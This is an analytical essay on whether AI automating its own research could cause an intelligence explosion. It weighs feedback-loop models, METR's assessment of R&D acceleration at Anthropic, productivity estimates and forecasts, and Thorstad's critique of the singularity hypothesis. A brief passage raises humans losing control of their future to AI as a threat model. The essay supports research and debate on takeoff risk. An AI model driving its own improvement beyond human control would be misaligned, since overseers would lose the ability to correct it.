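In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to its own development but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. The usual argument for one relies on three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

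Lambert first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Like Patel's critics, he worries that a better score doesn't always mean a more useful model, and he adds that the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

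*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, supports part of this. It points out that a system can keep producing better AI agents while the procedure that improves them stays the same. A system that gets better at tasks doesn't necessarily get better at finding further improvements. The growth exponent is based on the assumption that it does, because it counts every gain in efficiency as extra research labour.

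Some of Lambert's friction is already in the equations. λ allows for the loss and repetition that he says come with more agents and more computing power, and β allows for his expectation that AI research will get harder as it becomes more complex. So the disagreement is about how large these effects are, and Lambert gives no estimates. As evidence of growing complexity, he quotes the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but this compares AI research with a very different kind of research.

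If Lambert means that software efficiency itself will grow linearly, the growth exponent would have to be zero. If AI does all the research on fixed computing power, the returns would then have to be 0.5 or lower, well below every central estimate in the table above. But Lambert may be thinking of progress on a different scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. If a program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its underlying strength grows exponentially. Lambert's forecast is therefore hard to test unless he says which measure he expects to grow linearly.

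Friction could also affect some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at making its own software efficient, but not at most work in the wider economy. This would count as an explosion under the equations, but most people might hardly notice it.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Lambert gives no number, but Naam estimates, based on the best current data, that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies, but argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

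Naam's estimate uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which breaks the loop into links and measures how strongly each one responds to the one before. For example, if a 1% gain in software efficiency raises AI's capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up software research by 0.5%, the strength of the whole loop is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To sustain an acceleration, this product has to be greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, the loop is too weak, but strengthening the second link from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.72, which is enough. Because the strengths are multiplied, one very weak link can keep the product below β even if the other links are strong.

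Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the loop is, using a capability index that combines many tests of AI models. They find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%.

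That puts the loop below the threshold, as Naam says, but by a much smaller margin. Going from 9% to 15% requires a factor of about 1.7, rather than 5 to 10. Two estimates from the same model, published within two weeks of each other, differ this much only because the result is so sensitive to the inputs. The METR note describes the paper's calibration as very loose and a first draft.

Another reply is that, whichever figure is right, the loop's strength isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been increasing. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that people still do limit research output, and this limit rises steeply as the last of them are automated. When tasks are indispensable, automating 90% of them limits output to ten times what people could do alone, and automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. A loop that looks weak while people do much of the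 work could therefore become much stronger within a few model generations.

The loop's strength could also fall. Cunningham and colleagues note that software progress has historically depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth. Ord cautions more generally that returns measured over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because gains that are too small at one stage can be followed by larger ones. Naam's estimate is a reason to doubt that the loop was already sustaining itself in September 2026, but it's weak evidence about 2028. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

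### Which inputs come from AI, and which from other industries?

The equations have replaced a single large analogy with several smaller ones. Some of the inputs are measurements of AI research, but others are assumptions or come from elsewhere:

| Input | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Tests on published AI models | Estimates differ about tenfold |
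| Growth of research labour | Company headcounts | Some staff do no research |
| λ and β as separate numbers | Assumption | AI data give only their ratio |
| How easily research tasks can replace each other | Models of automation in the whole economy | Research may work differently |
| How easily labour can replace experiments | 27 company-years | The answer depends on how experiments are counted |
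| Shortest possible generation time | Assumption | Nobody has tested it |

The clearest example of a borrowed input is the value for how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the economy, and such models rely on how firms in general substitute machines for workers. Nobody knows whether coming up with a hypothesis and running an experiment can replace each other as easily as machines and workers do. This input accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, so an error in it would matter much less than an error about software efficiency.

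The lack of separate values for λ and β is a more serious problem for anyone trying to predict when a takeoff would happen. Researchers can infer the ratio of λ to β from the past growth of AI software and staff, and that ratio determines whether progress accelerates. The speed of the acceleration depends on the two separate values, and researchers have to guess at least one of them.

Jones's equation also assumes that λ and β stay the same as technology advances. Economists have tested it on industries where human researchers produced gradual progress over decades. An intelligence explosion would make software thousands of times more efficient than anything in the data, so the values estimated from that data may not apply.

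AI companies could replace several of these guesses with facts. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast software efficiency is growing inside the company, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests also requiring them to report their generation times, which would show directly whether the rounds are getting shorter.

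## Checking the model against measurements inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders access to some of the figures needed for these equations. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main cause.

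### A doubling with wide margins

METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on training, headcount, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

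That interval doesn't cover METR's choices about how to analyse the scores, and other choices give figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that rival companies tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 is the misleading figure. METR settled on "around twice" and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

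The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

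### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which someone would need to calculate the returns to software research. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of the total acceleration but can't see how strong each part of the feedback loop is.

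METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also notes that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticises redactions.

Even a heavily redacted assessment can be more informative than a company's own summary. Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated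 a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Tests and real research

METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Much of AI research is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on real work than its test scores suggest. Naam extrapolates from those scores that in early September the best models should have completed, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The task length Naam derives from OpenAI's records of its own research is about 12 minutes, and the length for Google is about 9 minutes. The extrapolated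 length is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. When Naam matches the models on both sides of the comparison, these ratios fall to 33 and 41.

Some of this gap may have little to do with AI's abilities. An agent can fail because the request was vague or because the idea was never going to work, and people give agents harder tasks as models improve. A researcher who can correct an agent in a minute may still save hours by using it, even if it often makes mistakes. But vague requests and failed ideas are a normal part of research, so a doubling on graded tasks could well overstate the improvement in AI's ability to do research. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has published so little.

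The graded tasks are also becoming less useful as a measure, because Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

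The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms. Suppose progress used to be three units a year, one from extra training computation and two from better algorithms. If progress doubles to six units and training computation still supplies one, algorithms have to supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If the two sources had started out equal, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

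Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so with the same computing power for experiments, four times the labour makes algorithms improve twice as fast. The speed-up in labour is therefore the square of the speed-up in algorithms, and a speed-up of two to three times in algorithms implies one of four to nine times in labour.

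Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If algorithms used to double in efficiency every nine months, which is roughly Tadepalli's estimate, then six months at 2.5 times that pace brings about one more doubling than the old trend would have. If that extra doubling means the next improvement takes twice as much labour, the speed-up needed to keep the new pace rises from about 6 to about 12. If the next improvement takes only a quarter more labour, the speed-up needed rises to about 8.

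Tenfold labour here means each researcher thinks, reads, writes and does everything else ten times as fast. Cotra compares it to getting ten working days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve much less.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table starts from a central case in which AI doubles overall progress, algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, and labour and experiments are equally important. Each later row changes one assumption, and none includes the final adjustment for harder ideas.

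| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | 3 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.4 and experiments 0.6 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Computing power for experiments is also twice its old trend | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, with 80% of the gain from AI | 2.1 | 4.3 |
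| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall progress is 2.9 times as fast | 3.9 | 15 |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters most because Cotra's method magnifies it. Using 1.4 instead of 2 cuts the labour speed-up from about six to less than three. The method also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If companies have found easier ways to raise scores on tasks that a computer can grade, the index could rise twice as fast without effective compute growing twice as fast.

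If Cotra's figures are roughly right, they help show whether labour can replace experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone can't double research output, let alone multiply it by 2.5. So either the elasticity is higher, Anthropic also had much more computing power for experiments, or the acceleration was smaller.

OpenAI has published some evidence that computing power is scarce. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on the company's most advanced model in August, researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models within a week. They evidently had other experiments that they had lacked the chips to run.

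### AI's share of the work

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September on how much of their research AI does. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. On its own, a 26% share implies a modest speed-up. If people spend the time they save on the remaining work, output rises by a factor of about 1.35. The share would matter much more near full automation, as in Tadepalli's model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

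OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use spent more than $600 a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) treated the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but OpenAI had called them "effort", and an agent that runs for eight hours adds a workday to the total even if it achieves nothing.

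Agent use is weaker evidence than research output because it measures what goes into research. It can rise because agents get cheaper or because people run several at once and discard most of the results. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists agent use under inputs and the company's own capability index under outputs. It also counts lines of code and experiments as outputs, although these too are only steps towards a better model. In August the number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

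OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. OpenAI adds that its researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the parts of research that are hardest to automate, so the overall pace of research will probably rise more slowly than these measures.

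Lines of code do at least allow a rough estimate of research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a speed-up equal to the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with this result. It hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work. If the two are poor substitutes, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, and researchers have put the time saved into other work.

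Some of that code may not be useful. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for each task. Kwa shows that adjusting for a figure in the middle of that range lowers the estimated speed-up to about two. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of their to-do list. Kwa's final estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5.

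The figure of 2.8 is far below Cotra's ten. Reaching ten through coding alone would take a hundredfold rise in code instead of an eightfold one. Growth accounts for some of the gap, because Cotra's figure is for autumn and code per person had already risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter. AI also helps with other parts of the job. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Cotra's figure is on the high side.

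### Why self-reports are weak

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. These reports add little support for the estimate, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

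Those tools are now long out of date, and the experiment is hard to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones who benefit most from AI, so a new trial would tend to understate its effect.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answer was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value. Someone may write three reports in the time one used to take without tripling the value of the work. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

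In March 2026 the median answer in another Anthropic survey was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Cotra's calculation, however, now implies an even larger effect for the autumn. Test scores are better evidence than surveys like this because they record what the research produced, but they come later and don't show what caused the improvement.

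### A one-time gain or a loop?

Progress can double in speed without a feedback loop that keeps accelerating it. A company might train a much larger model, which raises its scores once, or give researchers a tool that makes them permanently more productive. In the growth model, even a permanent gain in productivity speeds up progress only for a while, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. AI has to keep becoming more helpful to hold progress at twice the old pace, and its helpfulness has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate.

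The LessWrong user dprkay tested the first possibility by redrawing METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models in spring 2026, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz adds that the jump alone could explain the scores of public models, but not those of unreleased ones.

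Future scores should make it possible to tell these explanations apart. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that progress in October 2026 is 29 points a year. If the cause is a jump, it ends immediately. If it is a permanent tool, the extra pace from the tool shrinks by a third every six months. If it is an accelerating loop, the pace rises by 30% every six months.

| Explanation | Pace in April 2027 | Pace in October 2027 | Pace in April 2028 |
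|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A permanent but fixed gain from a tool | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Help that grows just enough to offset harder ideas | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| An accelerating loop | 38 | 49 | 64 |

METR's confidence interval corresponds to a pace of about 23 to 43 points a year. If later estimates are as uncertain, April 2027 will be too early to tell the last three rows apart. By October the loop should be distinguishable, though a pace measured over six months would be noisier than METR's estimate. Tests that are too easy could also hide the loop, because scores can't rise much once models answer nearly everything correctly.

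Even a rising pace of progress would not prove that AI was driving itself, because new chips could be feeding the growth, as stray neutrons did in Fermi's pile. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year. The best test would be to hold the computing power for experiments fixed and see whether algorithms still improve at an increasing rate. Generation times should also get shorter in a strong loop, according to Ord's analysis, so seeing that happen would be further evidence.

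Cotra's tenfold estimate allows another rough check. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% gain in research productivity per index point. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale and the tenfold gain built up evenly over the 29 points since October 2025, each point added about 8%, which is below the threshold. If nearly all of the gain came in the last 15 points, each added about 17%, which is above it. Deciding between these cases would require a monthly record of how much AI was helping.

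Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This scenario matches the last row of the table, but with the pace rising even faster. A single doubling is consistent with that outcome, but also with every other row except the single jump.

### What forecasters concluded

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, much earlier. It was published on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.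 Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

Ege Erdil, whose estimate of returns in computer chess was below one, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

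These figures are less reassuring than the date 2040 suggests. If an explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's figures imply at least a 20% chance of full automation in the next two years or so, and at most a 30% chance that it comes in the eleven or twelve years after that. That is roughly 10% a year until 2029 and less than 3% a year from then until 2040.

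## Judging the charge that the case is speculative

People can read the same measurements and still disagree widely if they began with different expectations. When progress at one company doubles, someone who gave a rapid takeoff a one-in-a-million chance before seeing any evidence has little reason to worry, but someone who gave it a 10% chance may have a lot of reason to. The charge that the case is speculative is largely about this starting estimate, which statisticians call the prior probability.

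The charge is old. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that critics dismissed the technological singularity (the upheaval that an intelligence explosion might cause) as "speculative and empirically unsound, if not pseudo-scientific". "Speculative" can mean that nobody has observed something, or that there is no evidence about it. In November 1942 nobody had observed a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, but Fermi's team had good evidence that they were about to produce one.

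In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) bases the charge mainly on a lack of observed cases. He wrote in November 2025 that there had been no instance of the intelligence explosion Good described in sixty years. He added that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had invented every major new method. This is partly out of date, since AI now does about a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. Nobody has yet observed sustained self-improvement without people, but it could hardly have happened before AI could do research.

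El Louadi also argues that returns are diminishing. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose about fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

### The claim that Thorstad attacks

David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and human history has changed fundamentally. He grants that AI may get close to human intelligence, but doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

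That growth would have to be extremely fast. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes 20. Most supporters of a rapid takeoff therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Many people who expect a rapid takeoff now claim much less than the extreme version. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, forecasts that automated research will fit about six years of progress into one. If software efficiency normally rises 2.5-fold a year, six years of progress is a 244-fold gain, or about eight doublings. Thorstad sets weaker economic claims aside in a footnote, as highly contentious but worth serious consideration. His objections can still be tested against both the extreme claim and Patel's.

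### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. Bayes's rule quantifies this by multiplying the prior odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of one in a thousand means odds of 1 to 999, so the evidence has to be 999 times likelier to bring the claim to 50%. With a prior of 10%, the evidence only has to be nine times likelier.

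The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine what the prior should be. One reason to set it low is that very fast growth usually ends, as it did for world population. It usually ends because easy gains run out, bottlenecks appear or physical limits get in the way, and these are three of Thorstad's other reasons. A critic who uses them to justify a low prior can't use them again as separate evidence.

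Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He adds that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from who works on it.

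This is right, but rising difficulty slows a feedback loop only if it outpaces the supply of research. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in that period, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, with no duplicated work, each would have taken less than 60% as long as the one before. Thorstad wrote in a blog post that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress must slow even when AI does all the research. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* pointed out that this doesn't follow, and that the paper it summarizes avoids the mistake.

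The paper also concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Eight doublings is a large advance, but much smaller than the extreme claim requires.

Bottlenecks are a bigger problem for the weaker claim. If part of the research process can't go any faster, that part limits the whole. A thousandfold speed-up is possible only if that part is no more than a thousandth of the work. Patel's sixfold speed-up is possible if it is up to a sixth of the work, but not if it is half. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best achievable, but the rapid gains in efficiency up to 2026 count against this for the software behind AI models.

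Thorstad next objects that physical limits stop most rapid growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits matter most for hardware. Patel's forecast could come true on existing chips if software became 244 times as efficient, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a larger factor than that between 2019 and 2026. But some of the "weaker" claims still require very fast progress. Ten times the normal pace for two years is twenty years of progress, and getting all of it from software would require software to become about 90 million times as efficient. Nobody knows whether existing chips could support that.

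Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains on the usual measures. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker one to a claim about how much research AI can do.

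| Objection | AI orders of magnitude beyond humans | Six years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Strong, because the effect builds up over many rounds | Weaker, because about eight doublings are enough |
| Bottlenecks | Strong, because almost nothing can resist | Strong if more than a sixth of the work resists |
| Physical limits | Strong if the gains need much better chips | Weak if software can supply the gains |
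| Intelligence lags behind computing power | Strong | Weak if more research labour is enough |

### Counting labour instead of intelligence

The commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* agrees with Thorstad that "intelligence" is too vague to support a tight argument, but he thinks the best arguments are about the price of research. If AI research makes a year of a researcher's work cheaper, the same budget buys more research, which can lower the price again. For example, if AI can do that work for $100,000, a 244-fold gain in efficiency would cut the price to about $410.

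This wouldn't establish that any AI system is orders of magnitude smarter than a person. The commenter replies that if AI supplies orders of magnitude more "effective intellectual labour" than people do, that matters a great deal in practice. This is a good answer to Thorstad's last objection, provided the extra labour really is effective.

That condition came up in the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), in which the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to critics such as Thorstad. A reader objected that two copies of an AI system are not like two different researchers, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy is as good as Ava. The reader answered that a company made up entirely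 of Avas would share all her blind spots.

Both points are reasonable. Copies can work on different problems, so a second Ava adds a lot, but the thousandth may add little if all of them overlook the same idea. This is a reason to expect a lower λ in the growth model.

### Turing's computer and Bostrom's library

Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't meet his standard. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

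Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. It can't show that the same relation will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also draws a conclusion about intelligence from an example about design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. It's also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so the example doesn't include a second round.

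These criticisms are convincing. But a claim about the next eight doublings doesn't need a law that always holds, so a single relevant observation could support it. That observation would be how much this year's AI models contribute to developing the next ones, which measurements inside AI companies are beginning to show.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more detailed argument. It treats the growth of intelligence as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further gain. Three of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance are that engineers could improve the first brain emulation, train AI on more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these reasons plausible but limited, since none shows that improvement would continue to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might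 be enough, or that AI might reach a point where its own reasoning drives its improvement. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope without giving evidence for it.

Thorstad may have underrated the library example. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data improved small models more than newer designs did. Better text contributed more to progress than Thorstad's remarks suggest, though it didn't produce superintelligence.

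Bostrom's model also relies on a reading of history in which AI's capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort, so each further unit of capacity became easier to add. Once AI supplied the effort in proportion to its own capacity, the growth exponent would be two, and the curve would go to infinity. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because research on chips became eighteen times less productive. By itself, this correction changes little. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the last, the exponent falls from 2 to about 1.8, which is still high enough for the curve to go to infinity. His stronger point is that doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double its intelligence, so the exponent can't be inferred from the history of chips.

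*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), a forum essay, calls Bostrom's arguments circular. It accepts that a new AI might absorb a huge library quickly, but argues that the important delay is the time researchers need to design the next, better AI. Bostrom's example gives no reason to expect this design work to be fast. The criticism is strong against a takeoff lasting hours or days, which is the essay's target, but much weaker against a forecast that allows a year or more for design and testing.

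### Is the weaker claim a retreat?

Thorstad dislikes the suggestion that supporters never meant the extreme claim. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, he called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said. He pointed out that a 2012 anthology had defined the singularity by accelerating growth and a fundamental break in history.

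He is right that the claims differ and that evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other. But the early literature was less uniform than he suggests. Chalmers's premises, for example, allowed decades for each step. The weaker claim could also be true even if it began as a retreat.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue in *Rebooting the singularity* that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much stronger arguments behind it and faces weaker objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar view. It finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

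People disagree about whether a short burst of growth would matter. A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* asked why growth had to be sustained, since a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. Thorstad replied that accelerating growth that soon stops is like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. The reader thinks the decisive change comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and lose control of their future, however much further AI advances.

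The weaker claim is easier to defend, but less follows from it. Thorstad notes that a slower rise gives rival developers time to catch up and society time to react. People who predict a catastrophe without relying on the extreme claim also have to explain how less powerful systems could cause one.

### The critics' own analogies

Thorstad's fishing pond is an analogy too. Its cause is clear: people take the easy fish first, so the rest are harder to catch. Something similar is probably true of AI research. But an improvement in AI can supply more researchers, while catching a fish doesn't produce another angler, and this difference could cancel out the growing difficulty. The analogy also provides no estimate of how quickly the difficulty grows.

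His comparison with population is less useful. Population growth slowed largely because of the demographic transition, whereas AI companies have so far responded to extra money by buying more chips. The example shows that accelerating growth can slow, but the reason it slowed has no obvious counterpart in AI.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems.

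Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem covers worlds with no patterns, while the real world has many. He used coin flips to show what generality means. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so it can learn the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, whereas Laplace's rule would keep giving heads a chance of about 50%.

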